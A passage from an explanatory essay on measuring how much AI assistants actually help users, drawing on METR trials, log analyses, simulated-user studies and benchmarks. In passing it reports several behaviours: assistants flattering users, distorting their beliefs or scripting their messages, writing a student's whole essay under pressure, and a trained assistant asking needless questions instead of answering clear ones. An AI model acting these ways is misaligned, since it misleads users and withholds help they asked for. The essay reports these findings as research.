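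Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 otherwise, and the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Over 246 jobs, allowing AI increased the time by an estimated 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

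These developers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how AI changed those times, which is understandable because a developer sees each job done only with AI or only without it.

The recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The assistant also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, similar to the fact about the shop's Christmas trade. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, which the model could not have known about.

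### What the later trials changed

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later estimates suggest a speedup. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and produced data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that, with AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (with an interval from 15% less to 9% more).

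Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and jobs that AI helped most. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs. One developer avoided entering jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

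Leaving even one job out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose AI shortens nine of a developer's jobs from 60 minutes to 57 each, and a tenth from 20 hours to two. With all ten in the trial, total time falls from 29 hours to about 10.5, a saving of 64%. If the developer holds back the long job, the measured saving is 5%.

Hours were also becoming harder to count, since some developers worked on one task while an agent did another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the newer models speed developers up substantially and that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

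Developers may also have become better at predicting which jobs AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial's data and estimated a 12% speed-up on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all jobs.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody has to work without AI, this design should attract keen AI users who would have refused the earlier trial. But it compares two assistants, so it can't show how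 much either adds to working alone. Because the task is assigned, it also can't show whether people use the time they save on something worth doing.

### Judging one's own answers

To estimate time saved, people have to imagine how long the job would have taken without AI. They also make large mistakes about whether an answer on the screen is right, which should be easier to judge. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once for each question. Participants then estimated how many they had got right, how many they would have got right without AI, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

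| Average number right out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Gain from using ChatGPT | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The gain is approximate because the measured score without AI comes from an earlier study of 3,543 other people. Still, participants overestimated their score by 3.5 points but their gain by only about 1.4, because they also overestimated how well they would have done alone. They were right that ChatGPT had helped, whereas the developers in METR's first study were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them. An evaluator who wants to know uplift should therefore ask users to estimate their performance both with and without AI, rather than rely on their confidence in the finished work.

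In this experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately, so choosing expert users would not solve the problem.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes the team's second experiment, in which 452 people worked with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly. The group with AI still overestimated its scores, so carelessness is not a good explanation either. Most people pasted in the question and accepted the reply, and they felt about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Such users cannot rely on doubt to decide which answers to check.

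This overconfidence is not universal. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group did slightly better than predicted, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI but no other help. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

That experiment also measured how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person felt surer about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A person whose confidence was unrelated to correctness would score 0.5. The averages were 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again too close to establish a difference. The two teams set different tasks and asked for different judgements, so it isn't clear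 why one found strong overconfidence and the other found none. An evaluator would do better to check a sample of users' judgements than to apply a standard correction to all of them.

### When to ask, and what to ask

A rating given right after an answer is easy to collect, and the user still remembers the conversation well. It can show whether the assistant was pleasant, clear and quick, but, like a thumbs-up, it comes too early to show whether the loan was affordable.

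Asking again in August would let the owner take the missed repayments into account. But a delay helps only with consequences that the user can see. METR's developers gave their second estimate after the trial, when they had done many jobs with and without AI, yet it fell only from 24% to 20%. They still had not seen how long each job would have taken under the other condition. The shop owner can't see the alternative either, and may blame the forecast for a bad summer that roadworks caused. The evaluator should therefore show the owner the original draft, ask what happened and what the owner would have done without the assistant, and only then ask for a rating.

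Late surveys also miss people, often the ones who fared worst. Suppose 100 owners used the assistant. The 80 who reply are £3,000 better off on average, and the 20 who don't, some of whom have closed their shops, are £10,000 worse off. Averaging only the replies gives a gain of £3,000 per owner, but the true average gain is £400. Public records of closed businesses could help account for the owners who don't reply.

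An evaluator can also ask people for their goals before they start. The owner might write "meet every repayment until December" and "spend no more than two evenings on the application". In December, the evaluator can check the first against bank statements and the second against a diary. Writing goals down stops people from quietly lowering their standards afterwards, as some of Zhu and colleagues' interviewees did. Asking also reveals aims that the evaluator might not have thought of.

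However, an evaluator who counts the goals people meet also needs a comparison group. If 70% of owners with the assistant meet all their repayments and 60% of similar owners without it do too, the assistant accounts for 10 percentage points, not 70. People can also set easy goals, or learn something that makes the original goal a bad one. An owner who discovers during the conversation that the refit would ruin the shop, and drops it, has gained a great deal but met neither goal. The evaluator should let people revise their goals, and record when and why they do.

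Researchers can ask about purposes more directly in a survey. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. One question asked how long they would have taken to deliver "equally valuable work" without AI. The median estimates were that AI had made tasks three times as fast but people's work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason for such a gap is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed it.

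The value figures are still guesses. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see finished work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know about the 2025 trial, or the staff may be giving that trial too much weight.

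Economists often ask people how much money they would accept to give something up, rather than asking for ratings. Collis and Brynjolfsson have used such questions to value free digital services, whose benefit can't be inferred from their price. In METR's survey, the median worker would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month.

METR considers this weak evidence. It had used a language model to estimate people's salaries, and some people would apparently have paid more than they earned. Workers are also poorly placed to judge the whole benefit, since much of it goes to their employers, and nobody actually had to pay. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. For example, respondents could name the smallest payment they would accept for a month without the assistant. A researcher would then draw a payment at random and give it to anyone who had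 asked for that much or less, in return for going without. People would do best by answering truthfully, because asking for more could lose them a deal they wanted, and asking for less could leave them with too little.

A person can honestly state the price they would accept to give up AI and still misjudge how much it helps them. Suppose a developer who earns $150 an hour has work that would take 100 hours without AI and believes, like the developers in the 2025 trial, that AI cuts this time by 20%. The developer thinks AI saves $3,000 worth of time and might want that much to give it up. If AI actually adds 19% to the time, the developer loses 19 hours, worth $2,850.

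The price people would accept to give up an assistant measures how much they want to keep it, given their present beliefs, habits and bank balance. A high price doesn't show that they are happier or have learned anything. A lonely person might want a large sum to give up a chatbot that leaves them just as lonely. The owner who has forgotten how to forecast would want more money than before to part with the assistant, so the loss of skill would look like an increase in benefit. Income also affects the price, because £100 is easier to refuse for someone who doesn't need it.

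### The same help in different circumstances

Two users can also disagree because the assistant really was worth more to one of them. In METR's 2025 trial, its value varied even within one person's work. Developers lost more time when using AI on kinds of tasks they had often done before, although the researchers warn that these smaller comparisons are only suggestive. One developer, who had never set up programs that run automatically when someone changes a project's code, thought doing so would have taken three hours longer without AI.

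The service research paper *Value, Variety and Viability* (Ng and Briscoe, 2011) defines contextual variety as the number of different states that different contexts of use can produce in a system. It is high when people use a thing in many situations it wasn't designed for. A kettle that stays on the kitchen worktop has low contextual variety, even if its owner enjoys each cup of tea differently, while one that travels between a boat and an office has more. A television designed to stand in one room may break at its pedestal if people keep moving it to show presentations.

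The distinction between personal experience and contextual variety is useful for evaluation. To learn how value varies with personal experience, an evaluator can do little except ask each person, but situations fall into patterns that the evaluator can sample. For the loan application, the sample might include shops with steady or seasonal sales, owners who do or don't keep the books, and banks with strict or flexible terms. Combining these features gives eight situations, which is few enough to test.

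Ng and Briscoe (2012) studied three defence suppliers whose contracts, like those Ng and colleagues surveyed, paid for results. Over three years and 50 interviews, they found that variation in use kept forcing changes to the contracts. They explained this with a principle from the study of control systems, "only variety can absorb variety", meaning that a supplier facing many different situations needs enough different responses to deal with them.

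An assistant can get that variety by asking questions, but questions take up the user's time. Suppose that asking which months the money comes in takes £5 worth of each owner's time, and prevents a £10,000 loss for an owner with seasonal sales who would otherwise have missed the problem. The question is worth asking if more than one owner in 2,000 is in that position. But 100 such questions would take £500 worth of each owner's time. An assistant therefore needs to ask about the circumstances that would change its answer most, and a test should include users who differ in those circumstances.

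Graders can also take circumstances into account if the evaluator describes them. An evaluator could show the same forecast to three groups of accountants. The first group sees only the request and the forecast. The second also learns that the shop has steady sales, and the third also learns that half the shop's sales come in November and December. Suppose the groups' average marks out of ten are 8, 8 and 3. The first group has in effect marked the forecast for an owner with steady sales. If half of the owners using the assistant had seasonal sales and half had steady sales, the average mark across them would be 5.5.

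This is much quicker than following shops for a year, but telling graders about Christmas also hints that it matters, so they may look for a fault they would otherwise have ignored. To test for this, the evaluator could give another group an equally detailed but irrelevant fact, such as that the shop sells candles rather than cards. The evaluator should also check whether the user would have mentioned the important fact, or could have supplied it when asked. If the user didn't know it, the forecast may still deserve a low mark, but that mark gives the developer little idea of how to improve the conversation.

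### Mistakes and missing measurements

When a user's judgement and a measurement disagree, it helps to separate what the user believes happened from what the user cares about. The developers in the 2025 trial who thought AI had saved them time were wrong on average, and being the beneficiaries doesn't make them right. But 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". Someone may sensibly accept slower work because it is easier, in which case the time measurement was accurate but left out a benefit.

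Continued use alone can't show which it was, because people who wrongly believe the tool saves them time will also keep using it. As with the students, an evaluator could show the measured results to a random half of the developers and compare how many in each half keep using the tool. The evaluator should then ask those who do why, and the next study should measure what they mention, such as tiredness, enjoyment or code quality.

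The measurement may also be at fault. A developer in the second trial who reported a large time saving could have been right even though the trial found a small one, because the trial may have left out the jobs that AI shortened most. Before calling a user mistaken, an evaluator has to check that the study included the work the user was talking about.

Sometimes two conflicting judgments of an assistant's value are both right because they describe benefits to different people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, which took longer and found more changes that needed revision. A programmer at such a firm could truthfully report saving time while the colleague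 reviewing the code spent more.

The second shop owner's praise in March contains both kinds of judgement. The owner said "It saved me a weekend", which is true, and only the owner can say what the weekend was worth. The owner also said "I can afford the repayments", which is false even if the owner sincerely believes it. Anyone with the sales ledger could have shown that before the application went to the bank.

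## Can chat logs or simulated users stand in for real studies?

To check whether the shop owner could afford the repayments, an evaluator needs the sales ledger and the owner's consent and time. Even short studies with people become expensive when many assistants need testing. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation with an assistant, and conversations averaged 28 minutes. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored 48,540 conversations with ten assistants. At the same pace and price, that many conversations with people would have taken about 23,000 hours and cost about $485,000, so the researchers had a language model play the user.

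Assistants also change faster than most studies can follow, so evaluators look for evidence in past conversations or simulate new ones.

### Sorting conversations automatically

A company can't have its staff read millions of private chats, so it has a language model read them and answer set questions about each one. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. The questions cover the skills of the user and the AI, how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, how successful it was, and whether the person used it for work, education or personal reasons.

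The Economic Index also divides use into augmentation, where the person and Claude work on a task together, and automation, where the person hands the task over. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. According to The Decoder, the sample contained one million conversations, including traffic from the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat service, up from 52% in November 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' API uses as automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. PPC Land reports that automation through the API later fell sharply, but attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

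Neither label shows whether the user benefited. If the owner who keeps the books corrects the forecast by chatting with the assistant, the conversation counts as augmentation. If the same owner corrects it in a spreadsheet, the log contains only one request and one finished draft, as it does for the owner who sent the forecast to the bank unchecked. An evaluator can use the shares to find which kinds of use are common enough to study, but not to judge which ones are worthwhile.

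Anthropic's logs also offer some evidence about users' skill with AI, often called AI fluency. The Decoder reports that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, and PPC Land puts experienced users' advantage at 10%. Practice may well explain this, but so could disappointed users giving up. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 90% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 70%. If the more successful half are twice as likely to stay, the remaining users succeed about 77% of the time, a 10% improvement, even though nobody has learned anything. An evaluator would have to follow the same people from their first week to tell the two explanations apart. Claude also judges success from the transcript alone, and it would probably count the second shop owner's conversation as a success.

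### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched chat logs for conversations that might leave people worse off. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for each problem. An assistant creates this potential when, for example, it confirms a delusion, decides for users whether they are good people, or writes every message a user sends in a romance.

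The researchers studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the assistant or a personal crisis. Software then grouped similar behaviour and a model summarised each group, so they could study patterns without exposing individual chats.

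The most common of the three kinds of severe potential harm was distorting a user's beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. Users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then said "it wasn't me".

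These rates depend heavily on the classifier. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Small error rates also matter when cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in a sample this size, compared with the roughly 1,140 cases it found for distorted beliefs. The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which lowers the count. The large difference between the rates for relationships and software is more convincing than any single rate.

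In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a higher than average share of thumbs up. OpenAI found something similar with its flattering update, so a company can't use approval in its logs to check for the harm.

### What the logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues could count regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Their figures would leave out someone who sent a scripted message, lost a friend over it and never mentioned it to Claude, so the researchers treat the figures as a lower bound. The shop owner's missed repayments in August would not appear either.

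A sample of conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were spread evenly across users, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of having at least one. If they were concentrated among a few people in crisis, far fewer people would be affected, but each of them much more often. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to link each person's conversations over time, which raises harder privacy questions.

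In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions, and reported first findings from a survey it had launched in April. The survey asks, among other things, how people think AI is changing their work. Their answers can cover effects outside the chat, but people can misjudge how AI has changed their work, as the developers in METR's study did.

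Logs also can't show what would have happened without the assistant, because they cover only people who used it. Someone who asked Claude to confirm that colleagues were spying on them might otherwise have talked to a sensible friend, or found an online forum where people agreed even more eagerly. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistant changed or different people were giving feedback.

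A company can fill part of this gap by giving a new version to randomly chosen users and tracking both them and the other users for several months. That would show what the new version changed. To learn what the assistant itself adds to people's lives, the company would still need to compare users with people who go without it.

### How a language model plays the user

To simulate a user, an evaluator gives a language model a role, a goal and perhaps some private facts. The model writes an opening message and then replies to the assistant until it reaches the goal or a turn limit. The assistant sees only the messages. In the loan example, the evaluator could tell the simulated owner that half of the shop's sales come in November and December, and instruct it to mention this only if asked. The evaluator could then test ten assistants with the same simulated owner in an afternoon.

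Wu and colleagues used this method to train an assistant as well as to test it. Ordinary training rewards each reply by itself, so a question about seasonal sales earns little, because it contains no forecast. CollabLLM instead has a model play out the next few turns after each possible reply, and scores the conversations that result:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

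Task success is measured by comparing the result with a known solution or a target document. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a limit. A model judge rates engagement. If the simulated owner answers the question about sales and the next draft is right, the assistant is rewarded for having asked. In one of the researchers' programming examples, a judge of immediate helpfulness gave the higher score to a reply that assumed, without saying so, how to process a text file, while the reward that looked ahead gave a much higher score to the reply that asked.

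In a test of the trained assistant, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. People using it were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people using the original model with an added instruction to ask questions, because that version tended to ask unnecessary questions. So training with a simulated user improved results with real people, at least for writing. Time was measured, but participants rated the quality of the documents they had just written.

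CollabLLM also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it failed to directly answer 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulated user matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and the same model judges, changing only the model that played the user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model, trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

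Then 283 people did writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The simulated scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and come from conversations with the same simulated user that was used in training.

| Simulated user in training | Score before training | Score after training | Real people's preference for the trained assistant over the original |
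|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to act like a person | 68.5 | 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 60.9 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants gained at least 20 points in simulation, but people showed no detectable preference for the first assistant over the original. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, while the model told to act like a person was cooperative and predictable. Apparently, an assistant can get much better at working with a simulated user like this without getting better for anyone else.

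Using a stronger model to play the user did not significantly improve the resulting assistant on a benchmark of real users' requests, but making the model trained on real messages larger did help. Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more fluently without writing more like users.

This result is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, in which Wu and colleagues also used a model told to act like a person and did improve people's experience. They instructed their simulated user to copy the style of earlier messages and scored documents by comparing them with finished articles, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on model judges. Each participant in Wu and colleagues' human study also rated only one assistant, unlike those in Suh and colleagues' study. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results. For now, improvement in simulation justifies testing an assistant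 with people but can't replace that test.

### A simulated house with real people in it

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates actions as well as conversation. The assistant sees a virtual home or workplace through the user's smart glasses and gives spoken-style guidance. A language model playing the user turns the guidance into actions such as opening a cupboard, and the software checks where everything ends up. In one task, the assistant has to remember where the user stored some tools. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 12 assistants tested, succeeding in 41.7% of the 120 tasks.

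Unlike chat logs, this setup includes a comparison without the assistant. The simulated user completed none of the tasks on its own, so the success rate with the assistant is also the uplift. But the simulated user is instructed to follow the assistant rather than act on its own intentions. A real person who had put the tools away would sometimes find them without help, so the real uplift would probably be smaller.

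To see whether the simulated user distorted the results, the researchers replaced it with three people on 36 of the tasks, with four assistants. They compared these people with four language models in the same role, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had used in their main tests.

| Assistant | Tasks completed with Gemini as the user | Tasks completed with people, average of three |
|---|---|---|
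| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

The best and worst assistants were the same in both rankings, and the middle two swapped places. This is encouraging, but four assistants are too few to test ranking rigorously. A random order would be at least this close one time in six.

The results for individual tasks are stronger evidence. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, Gemini and a person had the same outcome on a task 84.3% of the time on average, almost as often as two people did (85.2%). If their successes had been unrelated, they would have agreed only about 52% of the time. Gemini therefore seems to be a reasonable stand-in for someone carrying out instructions in this virtual world. The experiment provides much less evidence about people who ignore or misremember good advice, and in the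 medical study about half of the loss in value occurred after the assistant had given useful information.

### Users who are hard to simulate

Other comparisons have found larger differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

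An easy simulated user can change how assistants rank if it helps some more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks, and found that the error depends on the task. Simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company that relied on simulated users could ship a version that works worse for those customers without noticing.

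Simulated users match real ones better when they are given more information about the person. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people had worked with assistants on mathematics or documents. When the simulated users had profiles of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements. This is the most favourable result for simulation, but it only measures agreement on ratings. A simulated owner who was as pleased with the forecast in March as the real one would count as a match even if the forecast later proved wrong.

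Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models can predict whether people will rely on an AI's answer. In the original human study, 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. For college mathematics, they relied on the AI 90% of the time when the wording was confident and 15% when it was doubtful.

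One model never relied on the answer, while another relied on at least 83% of the mathematics answers, however doubtful they sounded. In a second test with larger models, the best still missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were also less accurate than assuming no differences at all (8.3 points of error against 4.6). Wang and Hu tested only openly available models of up to 72 billion parameters against one published table, so newer models might do better. But a simulated user that can't predict when people trust an answer shouldn't be used to decide which of two assistants is safer for the second shop owner.

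### Scoring how an assistant treats people

Some benchmarks score the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's outcome. HumanAgencyBench tests whether an assistant supports people's agency, for instance by leaving important decisions to them, encouraging learning, keeping appropriate social boundaries and not manipulating their values.

ImpactBench adapts criteria from HumanAgencyBench and many other sources into 809 metrics. 460 describe something the assistant should do, such as inviting users to weigh their own priorities, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as claiming to understand a user better than their family does. For each metric, a model writes three situations, each with an adult and a teenage version. Claude Sonnet 5 then plays the user for up to six turns, with private instructions to push the assistant towards failure. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and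 decides whether the behaviour occurred.

The ten assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. On the criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench, the figures were 72.7% and 45.8%. Scores were lowest for learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in".

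ImpactBench's failure rates are far higher than the rates of harm in Anthropic's logs because its simulated users were trying to cause failures. Reviewers judged that about 71% of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The benchmark can show how an assistant behaves under pressure, but not how often people encounter that behaviour.

Experts also disagree about how to judge an assistant. On those four metrics, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, and least often about whether an assistant had supported a user's learning step by step, although the judge model matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases that several experts had reviewed.

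Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they measure "behavioral proxies", not outcomes. If an assistant passes a metric for supporting agency, that doesn't show that it made anyone more independent. The metrics draw on research, but a behaviour that is a useful proxy in one experiment can be misleading in another. For example, ImpactBench treats doing a student's task without teaching them as harmful, but Lira and colleagues' letter-writing tool rewrote letters for people, who still learned from it.

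Researchers could start connecting these scores to outcomes inexpensively by rebuilding the assistants from past experiments and scoring their behaviour. A good learning metric should score Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor above their GPT Base, which probably led to lower exam marks. It should also give the letter-writing tool a high score. If the metric gave that tool a low score because it does the writing, the metric would need changing before a developer used it to train an assistant.

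### The test a substitute should pass

A log measure, simulated user or behaviour score is useful for choosing between assistants if it ranks them in the same order as real users' outcomes. To test this for the loan, an evaluator could randomly assign eight assistants of varying quality to several hundred shop owners and record who keeps up the repayments. The substitute would rank the same eight assistants without using those results. Eight assistants make 28 pairs, so a good ranking would be much harder to get by chance than with the six pairs in InteractiveWorld.

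The evaluator should also split the owners at random into two halves and check how well one half's results predict the other's. If the halves agree on only 22 of the 28 pairs, it would be unreasonable to expect the substitute to agree with the owners on 27.

The ranking also has to hold for different kinds of user. Suppose assistant A writes a polished draft immediately, while assistant B first asks about seasonal sales. Owners who keep their own books gain £3,000 with A and £2,800 with B, because they correct the forecast anyway and B takes a little longer. Other owners lose £5,000 with A and gain £1,000 with B. A test using a simulated owner who always mentions Christmas would rank A first, which is correct only for owners who keep their own books. The evaluator should compare the rankings separately for owners with different knowledge, ways of writing and willingness to check.

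Finally, the substitute has to remain accurate after developers start training assistants to score well on it. The model told to act like a person in Suh and colleagues' experiment did not, because the assistant's score rose by 20 points but people noticed no improvement. Developers can get an early warning by testing the assistant with a second simulated user that they kept out of training. With a simulated user based on later conversations, the same assistant scored 73.0, while the assistant trained on real users' messages scored 82.8. The human study ranked the two assistants in the same order.

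But a new simulated user may make the same mistakes as the old one, especially if both were trained on data from the same kinds of people. The developer should also give the trained assistant to some new shop owners and its predecessor to others, and see whether more of those with the trained assistant can repay their loans.

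## What would a complete evaluation look like?

Evaluators can't run a trial with shop owners for every new version of an assistant, so they first have to decide which versions to test this way. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation, and each more expensive tier can answer questions that the cheaper ones can't.

Testing the assistant alone shows whether it can do the parts of the job that don't depend on the owner, such as turning a complete ledger into twelve monthly figures that add up. An evaluator can run this test on the day a version comes out and reject it if it fails. Tests with surrogates, such as simulated owners, show how an assistant handles a conversation. Kulveit and colleagues would use surrogates only for screening and early improvements, because simulated people probably show less bias, tiredness and moodiness than real ones. Only tests with real participants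 can show whether owners end up with better applications, how long they take, and whether they can still spot a bad forecast by themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting the third tier with programmers fixing real software problems. They would compare four conditions: a programmer working alone, a programmer working alongside an AI, a programmer given the results of an AI that works separately, and an AI working alone. The last condition needs no participants, so a loan study could include it with little extra work by giving the assistant each owner's opening request, with nobody there to answer questions, and grading the draft.

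### Owners, assistants and usual tools

Suppose two assistants are left after screening. Assistant A drafts the application as soon as the owner asks, while assistant B first asks about anything that could change the forecast. Both run on the same model and appear in the same chat window, so any difference in the results comes from B's questions. An evaluator choosing between two products on sale would test them as sold, but then couldn't tell whether the model, the window or the questions caused any difference.

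The participants are owners of independent shops who already plan to apply for a loan of £10,000 to £50,000 within two months. The study needs real owners because it tests whether an assistant can draw out what an owner knows and hasn't written down. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and one had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Business students given the ledger of an invented shop would also be cheaper than owners, but they would know only what they had been given.

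Because the loans are real, a bad forecast could harm an owner. When an owner says the application is finished, the evaluator saves a copy, and an accountant checks whether the shop could meet the repayments in its leanest month. If it couldn't, the accountant warns the owner, who then decides what to send. These warnings can change what owners send, so the bank's decisions and the later repayments no longer show what would have happened with the assistant alone. The evaluator therefore grades the saved copies, which show what each owner was ready to send, and reports how many warnings each group received.

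A third group of owners works as usual and can use a spreadsheet, a bookkeeper or any assistant they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts practices from fields such as medicine and psychology into 33 guidelines, including that researchers should justify what they compare the AI with, whether that is no tool, a dummy version, another tool or standard practice. Banning AI in this group would show what an assistant adds to working without one, but few owners will have to choose between the assistant and no AI at all, and many might refuse to take part, as METR's developers did.

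The drawback is that the result depends on those tools. If most of the group already uses an assistant much like A, then A will appear to add almost nothing, even if it is far better than a spreadsheet. The evaluator therefore has to report what people used along with the result. *Cyborg evals*, a forum proposal, would avoid this by comparing only people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. That would be enough to rank A and B, but it would not show whether both made applications worse.

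Owners can use their assistant however they like, or ignore it. The main comparison still includes everyone in each group, because owners who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of the owners offered B use it, and it raises their marks by 10 points. The average gain across everyone offered B is then 6 points, which is the figure a bank needs if it is thinking of offering B to all its customers. The evaluator can estimate the 10-point gain among users separately, by assuming that the offer has no effect on owners who don't use B.

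### Keeping the groups comparable

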